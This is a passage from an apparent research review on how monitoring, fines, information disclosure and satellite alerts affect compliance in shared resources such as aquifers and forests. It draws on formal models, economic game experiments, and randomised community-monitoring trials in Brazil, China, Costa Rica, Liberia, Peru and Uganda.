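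*Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (He, Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) comes closest to a formal model of task substitution. In the model, users report violators, mostly when their own income has fallen, and a central monitor detects breaches at a fixed rate. The chance of punishment is a weighted average of the users' reporting rate and the monitor's detection rate. Shifting weight to the monitor lowers cooperation if the monitor is weak and generally raises it if the monitor is strong. For example, if users report 60 per cent of breaches and the monitor detects 20 per cent, going from full weight on the users to equal weights cuts the chance of punishment from 60 to 40 per cent.

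Taking the average assumes that the device displaces some of the users' reporting. If the two sources worked independently and the association acted on either, the chance of punishment would rise to 68 per cent, and even a weak monitor would help. The monitor's effect therefore depends largely on whether users keep reporting after it arrives. He and colleagues also found that users relaxed their vigilance when the resource was plentiful, and a successful automated monitor may make it plentiful.

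The model also has sharp thresholds. In one setting, where punishment depended on the central monitor alone, some violators survived at a detection rate of 0.739 and none at 0.740. The change is surely less abrupt in real communities, but a small improvement in detection may sometimes have a large effect, and a large improvement almost none.

### What members learn about one another

Even without fines, a record of who complies can change behaviour. Imagine 100 users, of whom 20 always keep the rule, 20 never do, and 60 keep it if they expect at least 60 users to do so. If those 60 are optimistic, 80 users comply and the optimism proves justified. If they expect only 50 users to comply, just 20 do, and their pessimism also proves justified. The users and the penalties are the same in both cases. When compliance is high, a published record can keep it high by dispelling false rumours, as the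 divers' surveys of their reserves did. But an equally accurate record would confirm the users' pessimism if compliance were already low.

The association therefore has to be careful about which number it publishes. In the example of 1,000 farmers, 95 per cent kept the quota but the detector flagged 14 per cent of members. If the association announced the raw flags as breaches, compliance would appear to be 86 per cent, and a farmer who complies as long as nine in ten others do would stop complying. Similarly, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012) that tax authorities may reveal that cheating is common when they announce stiff penalties for underpayment.

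Neighbours also need to learn about breaches for shame to work, so a record that goes only to a distant office adds nothing to stigma. *The survival of the conformist* (Tavoni, Schluter and Levin, 2012) models a resource whose users care about their reputation, and finds that enough social stigma against violators can make use of the resource sustainable.

### When control drives out motivation

In the models discussed so far, better detection reduces compliance only by spreading bad news or by replacing a better monitor. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model, it can also weaken the motives of people who would have limited their use anyway. Their model describes a subsidy to people who contribute to a public project. Extending it to monitoring means treating the subsidy as the expected penalty a user avoids for each unit of water left in the ground.

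In simplified notation, a user's reason to leave one more unit is

b + s + m(1 − d − ks)

Here b is the user's own share of the benefit from a healthier aquifer, s is the expected penalty per unit, and m is the user's own motivation, such as fairness to neighbours. The presence of control alone removes a fraction d of that motivation, and each unit of expected penalty removes a further fraction k. Without control, the user's reason to hold back is b + m. Introducing control changes it by s − m(d + ks), so the user holds back less than before whenever s is smaller than m(d + ks).

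If only the presence of control matters (k = 0), small penalties backfire and large ones work. The table shows units of water left in the ground, assuming that each additional unit is harder to give up, so that the number of units users leave equals the sum above. Here b is 2, d is 0.4, and m is 5 for the motivated user and 0 for the selfish user.

| Expected penalty per unit | Motivated user | Selfish user | Average if 60% are motivated |
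|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |

Control always improves the selfish user's behaviour. It lowers the group's total restraint when the penalty is small and enough members are motivated, so a community that already cooperates well has the most to lose. The expected penalty, s, is the chance of detection times the fine, so a partly effective system can be worse than none. With a fine of 4 per unit, detecting a quarter of overuse gives s = 1, which puts this group in the row where restraint falls. Detecting three quarters gives s = 3, which puts it in the best row.

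If each increase in control weakens motivation further, the outcome can be worse. With d at 0 and k at 0.3, the motivated user leaves half a unit less for every unit of expected penalty. Restraint falls as the penalty rises whenever mk is greater than 1. The original model does not specify a minimum for motivation, but if that minimum is zero, restraint stops falling at a penalty of about 3.3, when no motivation is left. It returns to 7 at a penalty of 5, but compliance then depends entirely on detection.

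Bowles and Polanía-Reyes discuss four reasons this might happen. A penalty can reveal that whoever imposed it distrusts the users or is pursuing their own interests. It can turn a question of fairness into one of price, so that a farmer thinks of the fine as a charge for extra water. People may also resent being controlled. And people who grow up in a community that relies on penalties may never acquire the motive.

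These mechanisms can also work in reverse. In experiments, penalties sometimes strengthen cooperation when peers pay to impose them on free riders. The model would represent this with a negative d or k. Farmers have less reason to see a satellite service as a sign of distrust if they voted for it and elect the people who run it than if a ministry provides it.

### Where the models disagree

All of these models allow compliance to rise where an accurate device can see. They differ about what happens elsewhere and afterwards.

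| Model | Places the device does not cover | After someone switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No change, or more overuse if people move there | Compliance returns to its old level |
| Reassured conditional cooperators | Compliance rises if the record shows that most people comply | Compliance stays high until doubts return |
| Motivational crowding out | Compliance falls below its old level | It recovers if the motive was only dormant, and stays low if people have unlearned it |
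| Task substitution | Willing members still comply, but breaches by others rise if patrols stop there too | Breaches by others rise until patrols resume |

The models also differ on small fines for first breaches, which Ostrom found in many long-lived commons. In the deterrence model, a fine smaller than the gain from the breach has no effect unless a heavier one is likely to follow. For conditional cooperators, even a token fine is useful, for the reasons Ostrom gave. If the mere presence of control weakens motivation, a token fine is the worst kind, because it does as much damage as a larger fine but deters almost nothing. A study could distinguish between these accounts by independently varying the size of the first fine and whether fellow users or an outside agency imposed it.

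## Experiments on outside enforcement and monitoring by machines

Few irrigation associations would let a researcher experiment with their fines, so researchers test enforcement rules on volunteers who play games for money. In most of these experiments, a small group shares an account that pays less per unit the more the group takes from it. The group usually plays for a while without any rules. Then the researchers let the players talk, let them fine one another, or bring in an outside inspector.

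### The common-pool resource game

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used a game that many later experimenters adapted. Eight players each receive 10 tokens per round and divide them between two markets. A token in the outside market always earns 5 cents, like an hour of paid work in town. A token in the common pool earns 23 cents, minus a quarter of a cent for every token that the whole group has put there. If X is the group's total in the pool and x is one player's part of it, that player earns, in cents,

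5(10 − x) + x(23 − X/4)

With 36 tokens in the pool, each earns 14 cents. With 64, each earns 7 cents, and with more than 72, each earns less than it would outside the pool. A player who adds a token keeps everything that token earns, but the other players bear most of the loss from the lower rate. The table shows one player's earnings per round in cents.

| Player's own tokens in the pool | Others put in 4 each | Others put in 8 each |
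|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 62 |
| 8 | 122 | 66 |
| 10 | 135 | 65 |

If the others hold back, a selfish player puts all their tokens into the pool. If the others put in 8 each, the best reply is also 8, so a group of selfish players stays at that level and each earns 66 cents. They could have earned 91 cents each by putting in 36 tokens as a group. Unlike Ostrom's herders, who always gain one unit by overgrazing, these players gain less from overuse when everyone else is overusing too.

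The researchers scored each group by the share it obtained of the extra income the pool could yield beyond what the outside market would have paid. Selfish players should get about 40 per cent. Groups with 10 tokens per player got 37 per cent. Groups with 25 tokens per player, who could do more damage, got −3 per cent, so they earned slightly less than if they had left the pool alone.

### Talking and fining

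The 25-token game gave the researchers more overuse to work with, and they tried several remedies.

| Rules in the 25-token game | Share of the possible extra income |
|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3% |
| Face-to-face talk before every round | 62% |
| Players can pay to fine one another, no talk | 39% |
| One talk, then fines | 85% |
| Group agrees on its own limit and fines | 93% |

These figures leave out the cost of fining. A player paid between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from someone else, and in the groups that could fine but not talk, these costs cancelled the gains. Groups that had talked once before they could fine kept 69 per cent after costs. Most fines hit people who had taken too much, but some players who had been fined took blind revenge on those who had taken little, because they suspected them of imposing the fine.

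In the groups that could fine, players knew exactly what each person had taken, which is as much as any meter could show, but without talk this brought no net gain. The groups that could only talk saw just the total, so nobody knew who had broken an agreement. Even so, a general complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to bring the culprit back into line. In the 10-token version, players broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions. These results give an association that is considering buying satellite images a reason to keep holding meetings.

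The agreements that groups wrote for themselves did best, and players broke them only 4 per cent of the time. However, two of the six groups that could write an agreement did not, and they earned 56 per cent of the possible income with a breach rate of 42 per cent. The four groups that did agree may have been more cooperative from the start.

### A weak quota in rural Colombia

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, ran a similar game with 112 people from three rural areas of Colombia who relied on local forests or mangroves for wood. Most of them knew each other well. In groups of eight, each player chose how many months a year, from none to eight, to spend collecting firewood. More firewood meant more erosion and dirtier water for everyone. The group earned the most if each player spent one month in the forest. Selfish players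 would each spend six months and earn only about 24 per cent as much.

After at least eight rounds, five of the groups heard that the government now allowed each player one month in the forest. After each round, the researchers rolled a die to decide whether to inspect anybody and drew a number from a hat to decide whom. Each player therefore had a one in sixteen chance of inspection, and the fine was 100 points for every month over the quota. The expected fine was 6.25 points per month over the quota, which should reduce selfish players' time in the forest from six months to five.

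The quota worked much better at first. The average fell from 4.3 months before the quota to below 2 in the first round under it. It then climbed as players learned how rarely anyone paid a fine, and in the last three rounds it was 4.1, not statistically different from the last rounds before the quota. In the nine groups that could talk but had no quota, the average fell from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed there.

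Cardenas and colleagues interpret this as motivational crowding out. Their evidence is the gap between what each player took and the selfish choice, which would have earned that player the most given the others' choices. Before the quota, players took about 3.5 months less than the selfish choice. At the end they took 1.7 months less, or only 0.4 months less if one unusual group is left out. That group became more cooperative under the quota and earned 641 points per player per round at the end, while the other four groups earned 296.

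Part of this narrowing occurs because the expected fine lowers the selfish choice, for example from eight months to seven when the other players take about four each. Yet players took about as much as before, even though the fine gave them a new reason to hold back. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model, this happens when control reduces the motivation to hold back by about as much as the penalty increases it.

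No group kept playing under the original rules for comparison. Players in such games often become more selfish with practice, so some of the decline might have happened without any quota. Choices were steady in the first eight rounds, which makes this less likely, but there were only five regulated groups, and the results from one contradicted those from the rest.

The inspections also did not make offences public, which Ostrom considered important in a light first penalty. The other players knew whom the researchers had inspected but not whether that person had cheated or paid. Conditional cooperators therefore learned nothing about whether others were complying, and offenders faced no embarrassment.

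### When outside control backfires

Later experiments suggest that the damage depends on who controls whom, and how. Vollan (2008), in *Socio-ecological explanations for crowding-out effects from economic field experiments in southern Africa*, worked with farming communities in Namibia and South Africa. He found that crowding out depended on whether the outside intervention was controlling or supportive, how much say the participants had, and how far people in the society trusted one another. Hayo and Vollan (2009), in *Individual Heterogeneity, Group Interaction, and Co-operative Behaviour*, describe a game in which 210 villagers from the same two countries decided, in groups of five, how many sheep to put on shared grazing land. After ten rounds, each group voted for an outside inspector with gradually increasing penalties, an outside scheme that rewarded people at random, or the chance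 to talk. Voting gave the players a say, but it also means that groups under different rules may have differed before they chose.

Graduated penalties alone do not make a weak outside regime effective. In a game played where the rule of law was weak, players earned an average of 13.2 per round with no rules and 12.1 with an outside inspector who used graduated penalties. Community enforcement can evidently be worse still. Players earned only 7.3 when they could punish one another, because the punishments were so expensive.

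In a forest-use game in Ethiopia, Vollan, Nuppenau and Gatiso (*Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*) found that imposed sanctions crowded out the players' own motivation when the resource was abundant but not when it was scarce. Electing an authority increased cooperation in both cases, and under scarcity it was far more effective than imposed sanctions. Members of an aquifer association might therefore tolerate new meters more readily after a run of dry years than when the wells are full, though nobody has shown that this result carries over from the game.

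Murphy and Stranlund returned to Colombia with Maria Alejandra Velez to run experiments in fishing communities. The benefit of a weakly enforced quota faded there as well, and the effect of letting participants talk to each other varied by region. In another of their experiments, fishers could vote on how strictly to enforce a limit, and 80 per cent did not vote for enforcement strong enough to deter a selfish player. Communities may accept monitoring more readily when they choose it themselves, but this result suggests they may also choose too little.

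There is less evidence on what happens when outside incentives end. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) gave Colombian farmers temporary payments for conservation in a decision experiment and then withdrew them. At worst, contributions fell back to their earlier level. This is some reassurance that trying an outside scheme would not do permanent harm, but the result may not hold for fines, which are a harsher form of control than payments. The effect of communication also seems to last. When Marco Janssen and his colleagues let groups talk only during the first half of a game, resource levels did not change significantly after the talking stopped.

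### Compulsory and voluntary disclosure

Meters and trackers make it easy to show every member what every other member takes, but this information can lead people to take more. In a common-pool resource game, Villena and Zecchetto (2011) found that players who also saw each other's individual choices and earnings took more than players who saw only the group total. The person with the highest earnings is usually the one who takes the most, and people copied that person.

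Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, tested whether letting people choose what to reveal would help. In a Montpellier laboratory, 104 students played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each could take up to 10 tokens per round. The group did best if everyone took 5, but each player always earned more by taking 10, and if all four did so, they earned nothing. In the first version, the computer automatically showed the group everyone's choice, without names. In the second, players decided after each round whether to show theirs. In the third, they could also report any number they liked, true or not.

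| What the group saw | Average taken, rounds 1–10 | Average taken, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice, automatically | 9.00 | 9.45 |
| Only the choices that players agreed to show | 7.84 | 8.86 |
| Whatever number players typed in, if any | 8.26 | 9.06 |

Voluntary disclosure led to less overuse, apparently because modest takers revealed their choices and heavy takers did not, which made the group's use look lower than it was. When players could type in any number, some soon lied. Those who lied took more than anyone else, including those who refused to disclose, and reported taking about 5, which they had worked out was the best level for the group.

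The advantage of voluntary over compulsory disclosure halved between the first and second parts of the game, and all three versions ended close to the maximum. The voluntary groups also took less in the first round, before anybody had seen any information. Being free to choose may have affected them directly, or these groups may have been a little more cooperative. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the difference. The main test statistic is larger than a comparison of eight groups with nine could produce, so the test must have treated players or rounds from the same group as independent, although the players were reacting to one another.

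Dubois and colleagues did not include a version in which players saw only the group total, so it is unclear from the experiment whether compulsory disclosure was harmful or just less helpful than voluntary disclosure. The experiment also had no penalties, so it did not test compulsory data as a basis for fines. A voluntary scheme is no use for detection, because the people it most needs to cover will opt out or lie. The researchers suggest combining self-reporting with audits.

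The result does call into question sending every member's readings to every other member. An association could require a meter on each well, give the readings to an elected committee, and publish only the total, while letting members show their own figures if they wished. The committee would have the evidence it needs for fines, and other members would not see the heaviest pumper's profits, which they might otherwise try to match. These experiments did not test that combination.

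### Who or what is watching

Part of the monitoring in these games was already mechanical. In Montpellier a computer recorded every choice, and in Colombia a die and a hat determined who was inspected. But the researchers did not test whether players would have minded a human monitor more or less. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who study surveillance, mostly with workplaces in mind, and their results seem to conflict at first.

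Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found that people were more willing to have their behaviour tracked by technology alone than by a person, because they expected less negative judgement from a machine and so felt freer. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, found nearly the opposite in four experiments, in which people remembered being monitored, came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm evaluated them, or imagined working in a call centre. Those under algorithmic surveillance generally felt less autonomy and criticised the monitoring more than those monitored by a person. They also did worse at the idea-generating tasks, and some said they were more likely to resist.

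One possible explanation is that people's reactions depend on who or what judges them. Raveendhran and Fast's participants welcomed not being judged by a human, whereas Schlund and Zitek's participants were judged by the algorithm. If this explanation is right, a camera that only records might be more acceptable than an inspector on deck, and a program that sets the fine might be less acceptable than either. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to confirm it.

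There is better evidence that the purpose of the data matters, because Schlund and Zitek varied it within a single experiment. When they presented the algorithm as giving people feedback to help them develop, rather than evaluating them, people felt less loss of autonomy and were less inclined to resist. A farmer may accept a meter that shows when a field has had enough water, but object to the same meter if it triggers fines.

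The setting could matter as much as either. Farmers gain water when their association monitors the neighbours, whereas employees usually gain little when the boss monitors a colleague. Association members may also be able to vote out the people who run the monitoring. Most of Schlund and Zitek's evidence about resistance is about what people said they would do, and neither study observed people who shared a resource for years.

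Experiments have started to put an algorithm in charge of the shared resource. Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, had a program decide how much of a common pool to give each player. The players could then return some of it with interest or keep it all. The researchers first trained simulated players to behave like people, then trained the program on them by trial and error. With real people, the program sustained a larger and more equal surplus than the simpler rules they compared it with. It adjusted how much it gave out according to how much was left in the pool, and it temporarily gave less to players who returned little.

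That temporary cut resembles the mild penalties in Ostrom's long-lived commons, although nobody had programmed it in. The researchers also studied the program's behavior and wrote a similar rule that they could explain, and players preferred this rule to the program's. The experiment compared ways of allocating the pool, so it does not show whether players would have reacted differently to a person applying the same rule. The players' preference does suggest that an association should prefer a program whose decisions its members can understand.

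### Which results are likely to hold outside the game

Researchers have repeated some of these experiments many times and others hardly at all. By 2021, the record for the main findings was roughly as follows.

| Finding | How often it held |
|---|---|
| Letting players talk reduces overuse | 24 of 24 experiments |
| Letting players fine one another brings substantial gains | 1 of 7 |
| A weakly enforced outside quota keeps working | 2 of 6 |
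| An authority improves cooperation only if players elect it | 3 of 3 |

Experiments have therefore replicated reasonably well the finding that weakly enforced quotas lose their effect over time, and the benefit of communication is among the best-supported results in this literature. The evidence for motivational crowding out is weaker, because a quota can also lose its effect when players learn how seldom anyone gets caught. The Montpellier result has partial support from an earlier experiment by Ursula Kreitmair, in which voluntary disclosure raised contributions to a shared project. The findings on human and algorithmic surveillance come mainly from studies that did not use resource games.

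In Colombia, players earned an average of 7,884 pesos in a session of about two hours, when the daily minimum wage was around 7,000, so they had good reason to take their choices seriously. Critics often say that the stakes in such experiments are too small to matter, and this applies more to Montpellier, where students earned about 13 euros. The Colombian and southern African players knew each other, although the rules hid their individual choices from their neighbours.

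The games' short length is a bigger worry. Nine or twelve rounds under a quota are enough to learn the odds of inspection, but hardly enough for a village to elect a new committee, change the fines or let an old habit of patrolling die out, so the games reveal very little about task substitution. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, credits such games with isolating the influences on cooperation by simplifying the trade-off between individual and collective interests. That simplification also removes the appeals, family ties and disputes over land records that take up much of a real association's time.

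The experiment's main limitation as evidence on automated monitoring is that its outside rules were deliberately weak. Cardenas and colleagues wanted to imitate the lax enforcement their players knew from real life. Under their payoff formula, a player whose neighbours all obey the quota gains about 43 points from a second month in the forest. A fine of 100 points would therefore stop a selfish player only if inspectors caught more than 43 per cent of such breaches, about seven times the rate in the experiment. A good meter on every well could catch that many, but a camera whose footage hardly anyone reviews could not. The inspections also never produced a false positive, so the experiment did not test how wrongful fines affect people's willingness to cooperate.

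In a 2018 experiment, Andreas Leibbrandt and John Lynham gave players individual quotas and punished breaches with a probability of zero, 10 or 50 per cent. The quotas had more effect when the probability was zero or 50 per cent than when it was 10 per cent. The crowding-out model predicts this pattern when the mere presence of control weakens motivation. Players also complied less when the quotas were less equitable.

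Stronger enforcement of one rule can lead people to break another. In an experiment by Bell, Petersen and Hautaluoma (1989), players could take too much from a common pool or steal what others had already taken. When the chance of punishment for either one rose, players did less of it and more of the other. Farmers whose registered wells are metered may similarly turn to unregistered ones.

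## Randomised trials of community monitoring, with and without satellite alerts

Randomised trials can show what happens when a real community without monitors gets some. The forest surveys can't show this because villages that hire guards differ from villages that don't, and the laboratory games can't because two hours is too short for people to form habits. In a trial, researchers choose communities by lot to receive a monitoring programme, run it for a year or more, and then compare them with the communities that weren't chosen. Quarrelsome and well-organised villages are equally likely to be chosen, so a later difference that is too large to be chance probably comes from the programme.

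Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), a network of researchers who run field experiments, coordinated the largest effort of this kind, with trials in six countries. The research teams introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and collected the same data in 347 others. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, combines the results.

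### One programme in six countries

Each team tried to offer roughly the same programme. In most countries, a local organisation introduced it at a workshop. A few residents then learned to measure the resource, received a modest payment for monthly or quarterly reports, and told their neighbours what they had found through posters, flyers or meetings. The table gives the main features of each trial, mostly from Purohit's EGAP brief of the same title.

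| Country | Resource and main threat | Communities with and without monitors | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Village groundwater; drought and overuse | 80 and 40 | Few communities kept the monitoring going |
| China | Urban waterways; pollution by residents and industry | 80 and 80 | Pollution fell only when the data went to the authorities |
| Costa Rica | Village groundwater; drought and overuse | 81 and 80 | The team tracked electricity use at the wells as well as water quality |
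| Liberia | Village forest; cutting by residents | 60 and 60 | Villagers gained more say over the forest but used it as much as before |
| Peru | Indigenous forest; cutting by outsiders | 39 and 37 | Monitors received monthly satellite alerts through a phone app |
| Uganda | Village forest; cutting by residents | 60 and 50 | Forest loss rose in places that nobody had to monitor |

The researchers estimated intention-to-treat effects, which are the differences between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not a community took up the programme. Leaving out the communities that refused would bias the comparison, because they may have the most to hide. But the method understates the effect of monitoring in communities that carry it out.

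Across the six countries, monitoring reduced use of the resource, and people became better informed about it and more satisfied with it. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues call all of these effects modest. The reductions in use were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, the researchers' term for people's disapproval of harmful uses and their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

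The trials also show that outsiders can start community monitoring. In five of the six countries, at least 80 per cent of the chosen communities monitored in every quarter of the year. But the teams took their measurements while the local organisations and the payments were still in place, so the high rates give little evidence of whether monitoring continues once both are gone.

Brazil was the exception. Monitors there had a sensor for measuring the water level in a well, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Purohit says that some communities could not use the instruments and that local partners were less present than elsewhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* describes the implementation as careful and places more emphasis on the communities themselves, reporting that uptake was less likely where leaders, or residents in general,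 found it hard to coordinate. So a device that makes measurement easy may be of little use to a community that can't agree on who will look after it, and such communities probably need help most.

### When better monitoring does not save the forest

In Liberia, the monitors changed how villages governed their forests but not how much forest the villages lost. Christensen, Hartman and Samii (2021), in *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia*, describe communities where the chief set the rules and made the deals with loggers and agribusiness. In the villages without monitors, only 5 per cent of households helped manage the forest, and households knew little about its management. Chiefs' accounts of past deals matched the forest loss in satellite images. Other households' accounts did not track the loss, and these households tended to exaggerate the deals.

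In each programme village, the chief nominated four people, who patrolled three times during the year and reported to a public meeting after each patrol. This cost about $1,200 per village in total. Afterwards, households were better informed, had more influence over the rules and were more willing to enforce them. Households also reported receiving more of the benefits when outsiders used the forest, and chiefs said people were scrutinising them more closely. But neither satellite images nor the researchers' three-hour walks through each forest showed any reduction in forest use.

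Christensen and colleagues explain this by what the villagers wanted. Nearly all households in the villages without monitors agreed that protecting the forest was important, but about 30 per cent wanted more small-scale logging, private farms and commercial concessions in it. Few households competed with one another, and only 4 per cent had seen households in conflict over the forest in the past year. Monitoring therefore had little to solve of the overuse problem in Ostrom's meadow, where each herder is harmed by the other's overgrazing.

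A programme can therefore benefit villagers without benefiting the forest. When 3ie (2025), an organisation that reviews impact evaluations, assessed 60 land-management programmes, including community-based ones, it accepted only evaluations that had measured both environmental effects and human well-being. *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia improves resource governance* reports a randomised evaluation of a four-year programme to help communities manage rangeland and cattle. The programme brought large and lasting gains on eight of thirteen measures of social life and behaviour, but no improvement in environmental or economic outcomes. Because it ran for four years, a lack of time is a less plausible explanation for these results than for those of the one-year trials.

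The trial in Uganda comes closest to testing one of Ostrom's design principles by itself. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021, *Can community monitoring save the commons?*) worked in 110 villages with legal rights to manage a forest. The villages already had clear boundaries, negotiated rules, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes. In three in four villages, somebody checked the forest at least once a week, but this was mostly an outsider. Residents volunteered to monitor in only 8 per cent of villages. The programme paid six residents in each chosen village to walk set paths into the forest every month and count cut trees, grazing animals and charcoal kilns. They presented the results on a poster at a village meeting.

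In villages with the programme, 74 per cent of households said that somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28 per cent elsewhere, and attendance at meetings about the forest was 12 points higher. But the main index of forest use did not change. The estimated effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is tiny compared with the usual differences between villages.

Satellite images showed that this average combined less forest loss around the monitored paths with more loss elsewhere. Around the paths, about 0.2 per cent of the forest had disappeared by the end of the trial in villages with monitors, against 0.4 per cent in villages without, a difference of about 450 square metres per village. In the less frequently monitored forest nearby and the unmonitored forest next to neighbouring villages, the programme villages had an estimated 12,600 square metres of additional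 loss. Measuring only the monitored paths would have suggested that monitoring halved forest loss.

Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that some villagers feared getting caught and cut trees elsewhere. Attitudes had hardly changed, as villagers with the programme were only 2 percentage points less likely to find rule-breaking acceptable, a difference well within the range of chance. Among them, those who went to the forest meetings rated the chances that neighbours would notice a breach and that penalties would follow higher than non-attendees did. The meetings did not necessarily cause this, since people who already believed it may have been keener to attend. Still, the pattern is what the deterrence model predicts when enforcement covers only part of a resource.

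The size of the displacement is doubtful. Two programme villages had neighbours with extremely high forest loss, and leaving out these cases makes the estimated increase much smaller. Residents of neighbouring villages may also have cut more trees themselves. Adding the private land around people's houses to the calculation brings the overall effect close to zero, which still means the monitors did not reduce forest loss overall.

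This result is surprising, given how often communities with accountable monitors succeeded in Cox and colleagues' review. Those communities may already have been better organised. A year may also have been too short, or monitors paid by researchers may not have answered to the village in the way Ostrom meant. Village leaders helped to recruit them, but the selection criteria were literacy, numeracy, a mobile phone and time to do the work.

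Eisenbarth and colleagues suggest monitoring more of the forest, or making it harder to predict which parts will go unchecked. Satellites could do either, because they pass over the whole forest, including the interior that can't be seen from the village. They would help less on a neighbouring village's land, where the extra loss was greatest, unless the two villages agreed to share the alerts and act on them together.

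### Satellite alerts in the Peruvian Amazon

Indigenous communities in Loreto, in north-eastern Peru, have fewer than 500 inhabitants each and hold territories that average about 6,500 hectares. Outsiders, including loggers, settlers from the highlands and coca growers, do most of the forest clearing. Some of them have arrangements with a community member or family that the rest of the community does not know about. Peru's government already had a satellite system that detected clearings, but the communities often had no access to its data and found out about a clearing when it was well under way.

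Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, tested a programme that Rainforest Foundation US, a non-governmental organisation, designed to deliver satellite deforestation alerts to communities. Leaders of the local indigenous federations helped choose 76 suitable communities out of 122, based on interest, logistics and safety. They then watched a public lottery that assigned 39 communities to the programme and 37 to a comparison group.

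Each of the 39 communities could choose three monitors. The monitors learned to use a smartphone mapping application and received a monthly alert showing where the government's system had detected tree loss, in squares 30 metres wide. They went to look, recorded what they found, and reported to the community. They were paid to patrol once a month, regardless of how many clearings they found or whether the forest survived. The community could then confront the people responsible, deal with a member who had let them in, or call the authorities. In terms of the four steps of enforcement, the satellite did part of the detecting, the monitors checked its alerts, and the community and the state remained responsible for judgement and sanctions.

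Three of the 39 communities never took part. One had a large stake in timber and was not interested. The other two were so close to illegal activity that staff could not reach them safely. The researchers kept all three in the programme group for their main estimates. Such programmes may be unable to reach some communities because those communities are under threat.

Tree loss fell more in communities with the programme, but the trial could not measure the difference precisely.

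| | Estimated difference in tree loss per community | 95% interval | As a share of loss without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | −8.4 ha | −19.4 to 2.6 ha | −52% (about −120% to +16%) |
| Second year | −3.3 ha | −13.6 to 7.0 ha | about −21% (about −88% to +45%) |

The 52 per cent figure is misleading by itself. It implies that the average community without the programme lost about 16 hectares in the first year. As a percentage of that loss, the interval runs from a reduction of more than 100 per cent, which is impossible, to an increase of 16 per cent. The second-year percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the reported 37 per cent reduction over both years.

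The researchers had committed in advance to a test that looks only for a reduction, which is easier to pass than one that looks for a change in either direction. Even so, the result for the full group of communities was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in any month. The first year came close, as a reduction at least that large would occur by chance 6 per cent of the time if the programme had no effect.

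The programme seems to have worked mainly by preventing large clearings in the worst-affected tenth of communities. In the half of the communities with more past deforestation, it reduced tree loss by an estimated 22 hectares in the first year (interval for the change in loss: −46.3 to 2.3). In the other half, it made no visible difference, probably because there was very little loss to prevent. With only 76 communities, a few large clearings in either arm of the trial can change the average considerably.

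Slough and colleagues compared their estimates for Peru with estimates pooled across countries, which were smaller but more precise. If monitoring had no effect, a reduction at least as large as the pooled one would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. This makes it more credible that the Peruvian programme did some good, but does not show how much. The pooled result is evidence about community monitoring in general, since satellite alerts were not part of the common design.

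Unlike the Ugandan team, Slough and colleagues found no sign that clearing had moved to land around the communities, though these estimates were imprecise too. The researchers suggest that geography explains the difference. Loreto has few roads, so loggers and settlers depend on navigable rivers, and indigenous communities occupy much of the land along them. Anyone a patrol turns away therefore has few equally convenient places to go.

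The weaker effect in the second year might mean that the programme was wearing off. It might also reflect a state campaign against coca growing in one of the river basins that year. The researchers found suggestive evidence that the campaign reduced tree loss in the most threatened communities without the programme, which would partly explain the narrower gap between the two groups. The drop from 8.4 to 3.3 hectares is also small relative to the uncertainty in both figures, so it could be chance.

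### What happened to the communities' own patrols

Before the programme, community members could patrol unpaid, with the usual problem of free riding. Slough and colleagues expected better information to make people more aware of deforestation and more willing to act together. A year after the start, they surveyed 742 households in 63 of the communities and found nearly the opposite.

| Survey measure | Effect of the programme | Standard error |
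|---|---|---|
| Ranking the forest among the community's main issues | −0.03 standard deviations | 0.10 |
| How much people would pay members of a patrol | −0.27 standard deviations | 0.13 |
| Relying on assemblies or patrols for information about the forest | −0.33 standard deviations | 0.13 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.27 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 39th percentile. These effects are clearer than the effect on trees. But when the researchers used only the blocks of communities where they had surveyed everyone they planned to, the fall in willingness to pay was smaller and no longer quite distinguishable from zero.

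The monitors became prominent in the programme communities, where 91 per cent of residents could name at least one of them. The share of residents who said the monitors were responsible for the forest was 22.5 percentage points higher than in communities without the programme, and fewer residents named the traditional leaders or said they didn't know. In the comparison communities, only about half of residents named the community government, usually the *apu*, or traditional leader, and the leaders were even less likely than other residents to say that the job was theirs. The monitors seem to have taken on a responsibility that had not clearly belonged to anyone.

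Slough and colleagues interpret this as task substitution. Patrolling had depended on volunteers, but the programme made it the paid work of three people, whom they compare to bureaucrats. In their view, the programme avoided free riding because it no longer relied on everyone to take part, but ordinary members became less willing to contribute because somebody was already doing the work.

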